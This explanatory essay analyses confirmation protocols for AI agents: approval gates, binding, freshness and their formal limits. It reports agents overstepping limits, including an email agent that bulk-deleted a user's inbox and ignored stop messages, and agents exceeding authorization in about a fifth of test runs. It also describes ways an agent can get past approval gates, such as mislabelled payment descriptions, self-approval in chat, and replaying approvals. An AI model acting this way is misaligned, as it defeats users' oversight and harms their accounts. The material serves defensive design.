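# What confirmation protocols can and cannot guarantee about harm from AI agents

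## What a confirmation protocol is, and what perfect approval means

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions in software or in the world, not only by writing text. Most current agents run on large language models, and people use them to edit code, book travel, pay invoices and sort mail. An action is one operation that the agent asks to run, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. Some actions are hard to undo, so many products use a confirmation protocol, a rule that certain actions run only after a person has seen a description of them and approved.

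Such a protocol has two parts, a gate and a quote. The gate is the software that blocks an action until it is approved. The quote is the description of the action that the approver sees, roughly like a builder's quote, which sets out the job before the work starts.

An action's effects are all the lasting changes it causes, whether or not the quote mentions them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that work on people's files, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

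Nobody can approve everything an agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges this for agents that run long chains of actions, and lists approval checkpoints as one form of oversight alongside live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review. So a protocol must first sort actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one common order, in which deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules then let low-risk ones through, and a person decides whether to approve the rest. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

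Vendors differ on which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the everyday example of a user who lets the agent read a calendar freely but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists messages, edits and deletions, changes to security settings, purchases and the sharing of sensitive data as actions that may need review. For the agents that companies build inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* makes human approval the default for any action that can write or change something, but the agent's author can change that default. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* forbids Anthropic's browser agent to make purchases or delete things permanently, whatever the user's settings, so the user is never asked to approve those actions.

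The law can also call for a confirmation step. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's work afterwards is not enough where an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It includes confirmation prompts among the controls a provider needs in those cases.

### From proposal to execution

AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, a manual page for agents on Amazon's Bedrock service, describes the simplest version of the procedure. A developer marks a function as needing confirmation. When the agent picks that function, the user sees it with its details and answers CONFIRM or DENY, and the function runs only if the answer is CONFIRM. AWS recommends this as a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read.

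The process involves more steps than the two buttons suggest. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business that wants to change the status of invoice 4711 in its database from "pending" to "paid". Suppose a person has to approve the change.

The agent first turns the user's request into a structured operation, in effect a function name with arguments such as an invoice and its new status. This proposal is only data and hasn't changed the database yet, so a gate can hold it for approval before it runs.

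The gate stops the proposed action until a person approves it. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's platform, shows how this works in software. When code written by the model calls a function marked for approval (in the guide's example, one that opens an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site), the system records the function and its arguments and pauses before running it. An interface then turns the record into something a person can read, such as "Mark invoice 4711 as paid?", and the approver decides based on that sentence.

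A reviewer can usually approve or refuse an action, and some designs add a third option. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that wants to merge its changes into a protected codebase. A gate, called a barrier, blocks the merge while a reviewer reads the changed lines and the test results. The reviewer may approve, reject or edit the changes. An edit produces a different action from the one the agent proposed, so it is simplest to count it as refusing the old action and approving the new one.

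A confirmation protocol also needs a rule for what happens when the user doesn't respond. In Cloudflare's sample code, if no one responds within seven days, the system raises an error, escalates to a manager, and does not run the action. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start automatically, such as when an email arrives, and pause at the confirmation step until the user reviews the request.

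If the person approves, a connector translates the operation into a database command, and the database executes it and reports back. Zhang and colleagues separate four jobs along this path: owning the task, proposing the operation, translating it into a concrete request, and executing that request. One program may do several of them. Separating the jobs makes it clear that the person approves a proposal, that the change happens two steps later, and that the report of success comes after that. OpenAI tells users who trade assets through ChatGPT to check the provider's receipt, because an approval alone does not establish that the trade went through.

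All of this assumes that the agent cannot bypass the gate and that the action carried out is the one the person approved.

### What products ask people to approve

The most familiar confirmation request concerns a single action. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. ChatGPT shows what OpenAI calls an approval card, which describes the app and the proposed action. The user can deny the action, allow it once or, on some accounts, always allow actions of that kind. Each trade needs its own confirmation, which a saved permission cannot replace.

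The amount of information in a quote varies widely. In a proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for messages between coding agents and the programs in which people use them, a permission request has a title, a description and an optional reference to the exact operation. One sample request names the file the agent would edit, while another contains only the title "Continue with elevated permissions?" *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared four approval screens in a user study, and they cover the range fairly well. The simplest shows the action without its arguments, and the second adds them. The third also shows the applicable policy and a chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth organizes the same facts around their cumulative consequences.

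*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a confirmation request include a plain-language summary, a colour showing how reversible the action is, buttons to approve, reject or modify it, a panel with the agent's reasons, and a clear statement of what happens if nobody answers.

A second kind of request covers a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes up what it intends to do, and in ordinary sessions it cannot edit the source until the user approves. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, also lets the user edit the plan. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) chose to write plans as steps in ordinary language rather than as computer programs, which would be more flexible but harder for people to understand. The drawback is that a step in ordinary language leaves more of the execution undecided.

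In their example, an employee who needs a shuttle to work corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot in the plan, lets the agent start, and later enters the payment details and approves the booking. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also separates plan approval from action approval, with a preview of the plan before consequential work begins and a confirmation of any single step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope.

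In the third kind of request, the agent asks for permission to act beyond its usual limits. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. In the standard setting described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can read files, make edits and run commands in its working folder without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask.

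Codex may ask the user to approve a single action. Other requests permanently change which actions need approval. For example, Claude in Chrome offers "Always allow actions on this site", which lets the agent take many actions on that website without asking, although it still asks before downloading a file, entering sensitive information or granting an authorization. Someone who clicks that button approves a range of future actions that the agent has not yet proposed.

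Products mix these requests, sometimes in one click. When a Claude Code user approves a plan, the first option usually also switches the session to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the individual actions instead of the user. Another option has the user approve each edit. Two people can therefore approve the same plan and end up under different protocols. Anyone judging a safety claim about such a product has to find out which quote, if any, covered each action that ran.

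Many agent products ask a person to approve individual operations, but automated review is replacing this in some products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found human approval of single operations in 15. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced automated review as the default on most plans, and an October update extended it to most Claude apps. Review by a model alone is not a confirmation protocol in the sense used here. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so human confirmation remains mainly where mistakes would be serious.

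### Perfect approval

Perfect approval is the assumption that the approver reads every quote with full attention and rejects any whose content they judge harmful, based on their understanding of it. It rules out approvals caused by fatigue, haste or politeness.

This assumption is generous to the protocol, because real approvers make mistakes. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans, and a later section discusses how often real approvers are wrong. The assumption covers only attention and sound judgement about what the quote contains. The approver may know nothing beyond the quote, and the words "as they understand it" allow for an approver who reads carefully but understands the text differently from the agent.

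The main reason to assume perfect approval is to settle where a fault lies. After an accident, it is easy to blame the person who pressed "Approve", and often that person really was careless. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis in which Fink warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented. Under perfect approval, any harm that still happens while the protocol works as specified is residual harm, which cannot be due to the user's inattention.

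Vendors can make approvers more attentive by showing fewer prompts, using clearer layouts and putting warnings in red. But if a harm would happen even under perfect approval, more attention alone will not prevent it, and the designer has to change something else, such as what the quote contains or what the agent must propose.

A user can sometimes do better than perfect approval. A suspicious user might leave the prompt open, log in to the account in question and look around before answering, and may catch something that a perfect reader of quotes would miss. The protocol does not require this check, so a designer who counts on it is relying on the user rather than the protocol.

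### The subscription example

In the example used throughout, a user tells an agent on Monday to cancel the household's unused subscriptions before they renew on Friday. There are twelve. The protocol requires approval for each action separately, so the gate holds each cancellation the agent proposes until the user has seen a quote for it and approved it. The user reads every quote carefully, but four things go wrong.

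1. One of the twelve subscriptions is an annual plan that costs 240 dollars. The agent never proposes to cancel it, and on Friday it renews.
2. The agent proposes to cancel a storage plan, and the user approves. The cancellation deletes shared photos, which the quote did not mention.
3. A quote reads "Cancel the music plan". To the user this means the user's own plan, and to the agent it means the family plan. The user approves, and the agent cancels the family plan.
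4. Eight of the cancellations carry a fee of 15 dollars each. The user finds each fee acceptable and approves all eight. The fees come to 120 dollars, and the user would have accepted 100.

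## Proving what the protocol does prevent

In the subscription example, four things went wrong even though the user read every quote carefully. A well-built protocol still rules out one kind of event completely, and the proof takes only a few lines. Each line relies on something the designer has to build, so the proof is also a list of things to check.

### The theorem

The designer first lists the kinds of effect that need approval, such as payments, deletions and messages to people outside the company. An action is protected if it can cause an effect on that list. The theorem needs five conditions.

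1. Mediation: every effect of the protected kinds passes through the gate.
2. Binding: the action executed is exactly the action quoted.
3. Freshness: the gate uses each approval only once, and only while the approver would still give it.
4. Sole authority: only the approver can issue approvals.
5. Perfect approval, as defined earlier: the approver rejects every quote whose content they judge harmful.

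If all five hold, no protected action runs whose quote the approver would reject.

The proof starts with any protected action that ran, such as a $240 payment. By mediation, the payment went through the gate, which lets an action through only if it has an approval for that action. Since only the approver can issue approvals, this one came from them. By binding, the quote they approved described only this payment. By perfect approval, they read the quote and did not judge its content harmful, because otherwise they would have rejected it. By freshness, no earlier payment used up the approval, and the approver would still give it when the payment runs. So the approver would not reject this quote. The same argument works for any other protected action, which proves the theorem.

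The result doesn't assume that the agent is honest or skilled. It holds even if the agent is confused or following instructions that an attacker planted in an email. This is the main attraction of a confirmation protocol. But the result concerns quotes that the approver would reject, not harm itself, and a harmful action can have a harmless-looking quote.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, checked a similar result by machine. They modelled their own approval system, ASU, in Tamarin, a program that searches for security proofs of protocols and for attacks on them. In the model, the agent is an attacker that chooses every action, can write any explanation and sees everything the gate sends back. They proved that an action runs under an approval only if the person approved that same action beforehand, and that each approval leads to at most one execution.

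The proof that the person approved the action needs three assumptions. The person must decide from the system's own description and ignore the agent's explanation. Only the person may register the key that signs their approvals. And the approval page must show the same action that it passes on for signing. When Kodathala and colleagues removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The proof covers a model of the system, so it doesn't show whether real people read the description.

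### Mediation

The most reliable way to achieve mediation is to prevent the agent from carrying out a protected action by itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that when people merge code, the person who approves the merge typically also holds the credential (the key or login) that authorises it. When an agent merges code, its process may hold the credential while a person reviews the changes on another screen, so the agent can merge without waiting for the review.

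In the paper's guarded commits design, only a small program called an adapter holds the credential, and it won't merge without a valid approval. According to the paper, coding tools typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach, which would let an agent bypass the adapter.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) compares several ways to route an agent's effects through a gate. A developer can wrap each tool in code that contacts the gate first, but a tool the developer forgets to wrap will act without approval or warning. Alternatively, the operating system can block every network connection except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then produces an error the first time it tries to connect, which alerts the developer. Network blocking doesn't cover effects that stay on the machine, such as changes to a shared folder, which need separate restrictions. Khan also found that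 in all five tested frameworks with an approval pause, the pause stopped only its own branch of the work.

An agent may also hand part of a task to another agent. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) requires approval for an action if any agent in the chain of delegation needs approval for it. Delegation then cannot remove the requirement, although the rule only helps if every agent in the chain is subject to it.

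An action that bypasses the gate leaves a trace outside the protocol. For example, if a payment appears on the bank statement but not in the gate's records, it bypassed the gate, so a designer can look for gaps by comparing the two.

### Why an instruction is not a gate

Users often tell an agent in the chat to ask before acting. This instruction provides no mediation, although it looks like a confirmation protocol. A case from February 2026 shows the difference.

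Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more text. Her instruction was lost in the process, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. She messaged it to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

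Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reported the case for Fortune and noted that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The mistake is easy to make because the instruction works as long as it stays in the model's context. Yue's rule existed only as text that the model read, so once the text was gone, nothing else prevented the agent from using its power to delete. A gate outside the conversation would have held the first deletion whether or not the model still had the instruction. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* adds that the agent apologised afterwards and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise was also only text that another compaction could remove.

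OpenClaw can enforce approval outside the conversation. As of May 2026, its documentation describes command approval as a configuration setting, and by default a trusted single operator gets no approval prompts. The documentation dates from after the incident, so it does not show how Yue's copy was set up.

Agents can also overstep an instruction that is still in their context. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks in which the user's request set the limits in ordinary language, and deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. Across 6,864 runs, agents exceeded their authorization 19.2% of the time, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and software. Having the models reason for longer made almost no difference. The rate in everyday use may be lower, because many of the tasks put some pressure on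 the agent, but the theorem requires it to be zero.

### Binding

Binding requires the quote to describe the action the gate is holding, and the gate to then run only that action.

ASU does both by producing the quote from the action itself. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate rewrites it in a standard form, so the same payment always looks the same. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the payment changes. The user's phone shows a card that the gate generated from the standard form, and when the user approves, the phone signs the hash. If the agent then resends the payment with a different amount, the hashes don't match and the gate executes nothing. If they match, the gate executes its own stored copy.

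A signature doesn't prove that the person agreed to the payment if the agent writes the description. In one attack that Tamarin found, the agent proposes to pay 500 to an attacker and describes it as "send 5 to alice". The person believes the description and approves, so the phone produces a valid signature on the hash of a payment the person did not mean to approve.

Banks already work under a similar rule. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of the European payment rules, requires the provider to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. Those two details may be enough for a bank transfer, but an email also has a body, attachments and perhaps a hidden recipient. The hash for an agent's action therefore has to cover every argument.

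Many tools for building agents lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three ran exactly what the person had approved, four allowed the action's details to be changed after approval, and one allowed this only for someone with access to the stored session. A designer needs records of both the approved action and the executed one to notice such a change afterwards. Comparing the action's effects with the quote is harder, and is part of the problem of effects that quotes leave out.

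### Freshness

An approval can match the action exactly and still be out of date. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that before an action is executed, evidence may expire, the state of the outside system may change, or a new policy may replace the old one. Suppose the user approves a cancellation on Monday, when the fee is 15 dollars, and the gate executes it on Thursday, when the fee is 60. The action is still "cancel plan 7", so binding doesn't detect the new fee.

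The simplest protection is an expiry time on each approval. A short one leaves less time for things to change but forces people to approve again more often. No timer can detect a change that happens before the approval expires.

Guarded commits tie the approval to the evidence the person saw. When the process starts, the system fixes which version of the approval policy applies. The reviewer then sees a frozen snapshot of the evidence. The system stores the decision with this snapshot and a hash of the code, in a ledger to which it can add entries but whose old entries it cannot change. Before merging, the adapter checks four things:

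- the work passed through the kind of approval that its route required;
- the reviewer decided under the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start;
- the code about to be merged is the code that the reviewer approved;
- any reuse of an earlier decision, or any automatic decision, met the rules for it.

If any check fails, the merge doesn't happen. A log entry such as "Alice approved" would not be enough for these checks, because it doesn't identify the code, the route or the policy.

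Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design only on synthetic plans and on records reconstructed from public data. Of 999 plans, their checker accepted every sound one and rejected every faulty one. They also reproduced the stored fingerprints in all 252,386 records that had them. They did not test whether an agent could get around the adapter in a working system. Outside facts can also change after the snapshot, so the gate should recheck those that matter to the decision, such as a fee, just before execution and cancel the approval if they have changed.

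A protocol needs a separate mechanism to ensure that each approval is used only once. Without one, an agent can use a single approval to pay an invoice twice. In *LAP*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol for agents that operate laboratory instruments, in which each approval carries a unique number. The instrument's software records the number when it accepts the approval and rejects any later attempt to use it. Kodathala and colleagues tested seven mechanisms for preventing repeated use, and five let an approved action run twice if someone restored the agent's work to an earlier saved state.

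Network failures make single use harder to enforce. If the gate sends a payment request and gets no reply, it can't determine whether the payment went through, and retrying may pay twice. Bindschaedler and colleagues attach an identifier to the request so that the receiving service can recognise repeats, but this only works if the service checks for them.

Some products deliberately give up single use, as with the "always allow" buttons described earlier. Wang and colleagues also list session-wide permissions in Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. The theorem can still apply if the quote describes the whole permission and the gate enforces its limits. In ASU, for instance, a user can allow similar future payments, but the payee stays fixed, the amount is capped, and the permission ends after a set time or number of uses.

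Reusing a decision because a new case looks similar is riskier. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated this with records of people accepting or rejecting writing suggestions, reusing a past decision whenever the preceding text and the prompt template matched. This would have avoided 72% of the reviews, but in about 38% of those the person had decided differently from the reused decision.

### Sole authority

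Many agents ask for approval in the chat where they work, for example with "reply yes to continue". Anyone who can write in that chat can approve, possibly including the agent itself. The approval therefore has to arrive through a channel that the agent cannot write to. ASU uses a key on the user's phone, which the user needs a one-time link to register. If registration were open, the agent could register the first key for a new user and approve its own actions.

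A second device is not always necessary. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a confirmation window on the agent's own computer, where trusted software produced the text. The results were the same in 137 of 140 scenario comparisons. But the attacker could not control the computer's display in any of these tests, so confirming on a phone still makes sense where an attacker might take over the whole machine.

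An agent might read a log containing the word "approved" and copy that word into the approval field of its next action. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that rejects this, because only a trusted approval record can fill that field. The gate also checks that the action's details, its effect and the decision to run it were all authorized for the same action, so that an agent can't combine permission for one action with the details of another.

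### Choosing which actions need approval

The theorem covers only actions on the designer's list. If sending email requires approval but posting to a public forum does not, an agent can publish a confidential document on the forum even when all five conditions hold.

In LAP, Zhu and colleagues sort operations into four fixed risk classes. Emergency stops are in class S0 and never need approval. Routine, reversible operations are in S1 and run freely. S2 covers operations that are costly, are hard to reverse or use up an irreplaceable sample. These need a fresh approval or a standing policy that permits them. S3 covers operations involving dangers such as lasers, high voltage and robots working near people. These need a signature from a safety authority and confirmation that the instrument's physical safety locks are working. Each instrument publishes the class of every operation, so anyone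 can check the classification before an experiment starts. LAP has no working implementation so far.

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, combines fixed classes of action with a language model's judgement. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before every file upload, which is always irreversible, and never asks before scrolling. Clicking a button could do almost anything, so the model judges whether each click needs the user's approval.

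With fixed classes, a designer can promise in advance which actions will wait for approval. If a model decides, an action runs without approval whenever the model wrongly considers it harmless, so the model's error rate limits the guarantee. A fixed list, however, can't distinguish a button that closes a window from one that places an order. A sensible combination is to let the model require approval for actions outside the list but not waive it for actions on the list, so the theorem still holds for those listed actions.

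The list should describe actions by what they can do, since their names may be misleading. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that requires approval for emails to outsiders. An agent could send the same information in a calendar invitation. If the rule covers any action that transmits information outside the organization, both the email and the invitation need approval. The agent's account of an action shouldn't determine whether it needs approval either. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' scenarios, the agent's claim that the user had requested a change was enough to skip the approval.

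Real approvers get tired, so requiring approval for more actions can make each approval less careful. If approvers were perfect, the safest list would include every action, and the only drawback would be the time it took. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a similar problem with sorting actions, where categories that are too coarse block safe actions and very fine ones are hard to maintain.

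### What can still go wrong

Suppose that all five conditions hold and harm happens anyway. Four questions, asked in order, show where it came from.

| Question | If the answer is no, the harm came from | In the subscription example |
|---|---|---|
| Did a gated action contribute to the harm? | something the agent left undone, or an action that needed no approval | The annual plan renews for 240 dollars |
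| Would one gated action have caused the harm by itself? | several actions together | The fees add up to 120 dollars |
| Did the quote for that action mention the harmful effect? | an effect outside the quote | The shared photos disappear |
| Did the approver understand the quote that way? | a quote that the approver and the agent understood differently | The agent cancels the family plan |

If all four answers are yes, the approver knew about the harm and approved the action. Each question has only two possible answers, so either all four are yes or at least one is no.

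Each accident goes in one row but may have more than one remedy. If the eight quotes had also left out the fees, the 120-dollar loss would still go under "several actions together", even though better quotes might have prevented it. A designer should therefore go through all four questions, even after finding an answer.

The harms in the table remain even after the designer has built everything the theorem requires. A stricter gate won't help with the annual plan, for example, because a gate can stop actions but cannot make the agent propose one. Yue's deleted emails don't belong in the table because her setup lacked mediation, one of the theorem's conditions, and building a gate would have prevented the harm.

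### Harm that the approver accepts

A perfect approver could still knowingly approve harm, because they use their own judgement of what counts as harmful. They may think the benefits justify the harm, or they may give little weight to harm that falls on someone else.

A user who knowingly chooses to pay a 15-dollar fee to cancel an expensive subscription incurs a cost of the first sort. This is hardly a failure of the protocol, since confirmation exists so that people can make such decisions themselves.

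Harm to other people is more serious. Suppose a quote reads "Cancel the film plan. This deletes your sister's profile and her saved list." The user understands it, no longer wants to pay for the plan, and approves. The sister loses her list without being asked. Many agent actions affect people other than the user, such as sending messages, editing shared documents or publishing posts. The user could also want the harm. Kodathala and colleagues explicitly exclude from their guarantee cases where a person knowingly approves a harmful action that the system has described truthfully.

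The designer can forbid some actions whatever the user says, which prevents harm that more careful reading or a better quote would not. A ban also blocks legitimate uses, so it suits actions that are rarely worth the risk.

Another option is to change who approves. In LAP's S3 class, the researcher's agent can't authorise a dangerous operation without a signature from the safety authority. In guarded commits, the policy can require a reviewer with particular qualifications, although the design allows only one decision-maker at each gate. For the film plan, the system could ask the sister as well as the user.

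Asking everyone affected for approval quickly becomes impractical, because each additional approver can delay or block the action, and the system often can't know who will be affected by a public post or a forwarded email. Even when the protocol works as specified, it protects people who aren't asked only as far as the approver considers their interests. A truthful safety claim therefore has to name the person whose judgement it relies on. For example, "No payment runs that the account holder would reject" can be true of a protocol that lets one holder of a joint account empty it without the other's approval.

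## Checking for harm from what the agent leaves undone

In the subscription example, the annual plan renewed for 240 dollars because the agent never proposed to cancel it. The theorem still held because it covers only protected actions that run. An agent that does nothing satisfies it, even if its inaction causes harm. To cover this kind of harm, a designer has to look at the agent's obligations, meaning the actions it must take to avoid harm.

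### How inaction causes harm

Inaction could hurt the household in at least five ways.

- The agent never proposes the action, as with the annual plan.
- The answer comes too late. The quote reaches the user's phone on Thursday evening, the user is on a flight, and the plan renews before the plane lands.
- A sequence stops halfway. The agent is moving the family to a new phone plan. It cancels the old plan with approval, then crashes before ordering the new one, and the family has no phone service.
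- A refusal causes the harm. The user sees a 15-dollar cancellation fee, judges it harmful and rejects the quote, and the plan renews for 240 dollars.
- The agent fails to warn. While logged in to an account, it reads a notice that the renewal has moved from Friday to Wednesday, and it doesn't tell the user.

Perfect approval prevents none of these harms, because it covers only how the approver handles a quote. In most of these cases, the missing action had no quote, or the user saw the quote too late. The user who refused read and judged the quote, but it included only the consequences of cancelling. When an action has a deadline, its quote should also include the consequences of not acting.

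The phone plan example shows that an approved action can make an omission hard to spot. The approved cancellation contributed to the harm, so the answer to the first question in the earlier table is "yes", but the family's problem was that a second action never ran. Designers should therefore check for missing actions even when an approved action was clearly involved.

Making the gate stricter doesn't prevent harm from inaction, because a gate that only blocks actions can't make the agent propose one. It can even add to that harm, because more actions have to wait for an answer.

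### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists worked out the limits of such gates long before AI agents existed. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before any step that would break a rule, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties.

A property, in this sense, is a rule that one can check on a single run of a system without looking at other runs. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, if a run breaks the rule, it does so at some definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Write P for the set of runs that obey the rule, σ for a run and σ[..i] for its first i steps. Then P is a safety property if:

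whenever σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

"No payment runs without approval" is a safety property because a single unapproved payment permanently violates it. The theorem in the previous section also states a safety property.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite run σ has some continuation τ such that στ ∈ P. "The agent eventually cancels the annual plan" is a liveness property. However long the agent has done nothing, it could still cancel the plan later, so no finite record can show that it violated the property.

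In Schneider's proof, a halting monitor observes only the steps so far, and the program might stop at any moment. Any partial run the monitor allows may turn out to be the whole run, so the monitor must halt any partial run that breaks the rule, even if later steps would have repaired it. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it never rejects it. Only safety properties allow a monitor to do both. To enforce "eventually cancels", the monitor would have to halt the agent at its first step, because the plan is still active then.

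Schneider gives an example from online commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service. But the monitor can't guarantee that the customer gets the service, because the seller can still do nothing. Likewise, a monitor can't guarantee that an agent allowed to cancel the annual plan will do so.

### Why blocking cannot enforce a deadline

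An instruction with a deadline, such as "Cancel the plan before Friday", has a definite moment of failure, so it is a safety property by the definition above. But Schneider noted that monitors can't enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A monitor can't enforce that rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it reaches the limit.

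*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives an exact account of which policies a monitor can enforce. It divides events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones the monitor can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Roughly, a monitor can enforce a policy if the event that breaks it is always controllable. The paper works through two policies for a system whose clock ticks once per time unit.

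The first policy forbids any login for three time units after a failure. When the monitor observes a failure, it counts ticks and blocks every login until enough have passed. The formal version waits for the fourth tick, which ensures three full time units even if the failure came just before the first. The policy is enforceable because only a login can break it and the monitor can block logins, even though it can't prevent the failure or the ticks.

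The second policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request, unless the system stops in the meantime. Suppose a request arrives and three ticks pass without a delivery. The run still obeys the policy, because the delivery could come before the next tick, so the monitor has to let it continue. If the fourth tick comes first, it breaks the policy, and the monitor cannot enforce the policy because it could not have blocked that tick.

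The monitor could avoid the violation by blocking the request at the start. But Basin and colleagues also require a monitor not to interfere with runs that obey the policy, and blocking at the start would stop requests that the system would have served on time. A designer might accept this in some cases, for example by having the gate reject a job that arrives too late to finish.

Cancelling the annual plan before Friday is like the second policy. The user's instruction is the request, the cancellation is the delivery, and the gate cannot stop the deadline from passing. For any rule, a designer can ask which event would break it. Blocking is enough if that event is an action the gate can block, but if it is the passing of time, someone or something has to act before the deadline.

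### Monitors that can act

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. Such monitors can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. The monitor holds back each action but reports to the program that the action succeeded. It releases the held actions once they form a sequence that obeys the rule.

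One of their examples is a rule that a program that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back every action until the program requests the audit. If the program never requests it, none of its actions take effect, and a run with no actions satisfies the rule. The monitor therefore enforces the rule without causing an audit. A gate could likewise hold back eleven cancellations until the agent proposes the twelfth, but if the agent never proposed it, all twelve subscriptions would renew.

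This power also has practical limits. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email if the program needs the reply. It also can't safely delay an action whose result depends on when it runs, or insert an action that needs a secret key the monitor doesn't have. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in a system that holds back an AI agent's effects while the agent keeps working. If the agent needs the real answer to a request, the system has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

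Even without these practical limits, a monitor cannot enforce some rules, such as the rule that a program must eventually close whatever it opens. If the program uses only one resource, the monitor can hold back each opening until the matching closing arrives. If it uses two, the program can keep opening one before it closes the other, so the monitor may never reach a point where both are closed and it can release the actions it is holding.

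*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) sorts actions into four kinds: those a monitor can both insert and block, only insert, only block, or only observe. It classes sending an email as an action a monitor can only block. An action's kind can change with the design. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) notes that what an enforcer can cause or suppress depends on what the system does and how it connects to the enforcer. A gate that has the login for a streaming service might be able to cancel the plan itself, while a gate without the login can only block a cancellation.

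Newer tools can act before a deadline passes. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) presents EnfGuard, which can issue commands at any time, not just in response to an action. In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues developed a method for enforcing rules with time limits in this way. Such an enforcer could satisfy the delivery policy if it could make the delivery itself. Tools for AI agents don't always have this ability to act before a deadline. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which presents the FORGE framework, leaves direct support for obligations with time limits to future work.

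If the gate in a confirmation protocol inserts a cancellation that nobody approved, it breaks the guarantee it was supposed to provide. The gate therefore needs advance approval for any protected action it might insert.

### How often agents leave duties undone

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, measured how often coding agents skip required safety steps. They used SusVibes, a benchmark that tests separately whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure, and kept only the runs in which the code worked. For each of these runs that failed the security tests, they used GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to classify whether the agent had done something forbidden, failed to do something required, or both.

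Agents running on the model GLM-5.3 left an obligation unfulfilled in 56.92% of runs and took a forbidden action in 30.00%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. In one run, the agent added a "Remember me" option to the login of Rdiffweb, a program for managing backups. The option worked and passed its tests, but the agent never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie could still open the account.

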